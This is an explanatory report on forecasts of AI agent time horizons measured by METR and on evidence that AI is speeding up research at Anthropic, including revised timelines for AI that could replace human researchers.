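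Greenblatt had also seen good arguments that progress would be very fast in 2025 and that the time horizon might reach 8 hours by August. GPT-5 reached about 2 hours and 17 minutes on the first suite, and he concluded that progress was only about 50% faster than the historical rate. A model passed 8 hours about six months later.

Other forecasts were too cautious. On January 14, 2026, the researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted a horizon of 24 hours at the end of that year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. The long-run trend implied slightly less than 20 hours, and she raised her estimate a little in case growth had sped up. In February, Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, it solved 14 at least once but only four reliably.

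In March, Cotra, who had since joined METR, raised her forecast to more than 100 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. By November the longest measured horizon was about 40 hours, at the top of her original range. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, going from 40 hours to 100 would take almost five more months. Her first forecast underweighted the recent acceleration, and the revision probably relied too heavily on one strong model.

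Cotra also doubted that the time horizon would remain meaningful at such lengths. A one-hour bug fix is hard to split between people, but a team can divide up a month-long software project. If agents could do the same, an agent that reliably finished 80-hour tasks might make steady progress on projects of any size. She thought this probably wouldn't work completely, because dividing up a six-month project well might take two months.

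METR's data do not yet clearly show the slowdown that another forecast predicted for 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of computing budgets. From Opus 4.5 to GPT-6 Astra, horizons doubled every 4.1 months or less, close to the 3.7 months of the preceding period. Starting from Opus 4.6 gives a doubling time of 5.5 months or less, which could be the beginning of a slowdown. But on unpublished tasks alone, Opus 4.6's horizon was 7 hours and 11 minutes instead of 12 hours, and starting from that figure gives a doubling time of 3.8 months or less. The forecast also allows another year for the slowdown to appear.

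### How much AI speeds up research at Anthropic

If AI is speeding up its own development, the evidence should appear first inside the companies that build it. In its October 2026 assessment of Anthropic, METR estimated that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. According to Mowshowitz, METR also saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. Most of that earlier period came after the first reasoning models, so this would be a second acceleration.

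METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) interpreted this as AI alone making progress 1.7 times as fast, which agrees with 2^0.8 ≈ 1.74. The group, which had written AI 2027, estimated that this put AI's contribution to research five months ahead of that scenario, even though benchmark horizons were behind it. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

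Lifland and colleagues now expect AI that could replace all of a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Their simplest method extends the recent pace in a straight line, with no further acceleration, and gives dates in the second half of 2027. An exponential projection of how much employees say AI increases their output gives mid-2028, but Lifland and colleagues warn that employees may be overestimating this increase.

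Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had from 2021 to 2024. When Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, put this figure into several economic models, all of them implied that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's output. He assumed the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagreed with his conclusions. A shortage of computers for experiments could also make AI progress speed up less than researchers' output.

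Public models give weaker evidence of a second acceleration. Mowshowitz concedes that, judging by them alone, one could argue that Anthropic's Mythos model was a single jump and not a lasting change of pace. Adding Anthropic's unreleased models raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 times to about 1.9, so the result depends on a few recent models that outsiders can't test.

Outsiders also can't examine most of the other evidence, which Anthropic redacted, saying it could help competitors. According to METR, much of this material had several plausible interpretations, and both METR's and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to combine it.

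METR's public time horizons do not show a twofold speed-up either. If the doubling time had halved from 3.7 months after Opus 4.5, the best horizon would have reached nearly 500 hours by November 2026, but the measured figure was about 40 hours. Anthropic's unreleased models may be well ahead of the public ones, or the speed-up may be too recent to have had much effect on released models. Anthropic's progress may also have sped up by less than METR's central estimate.
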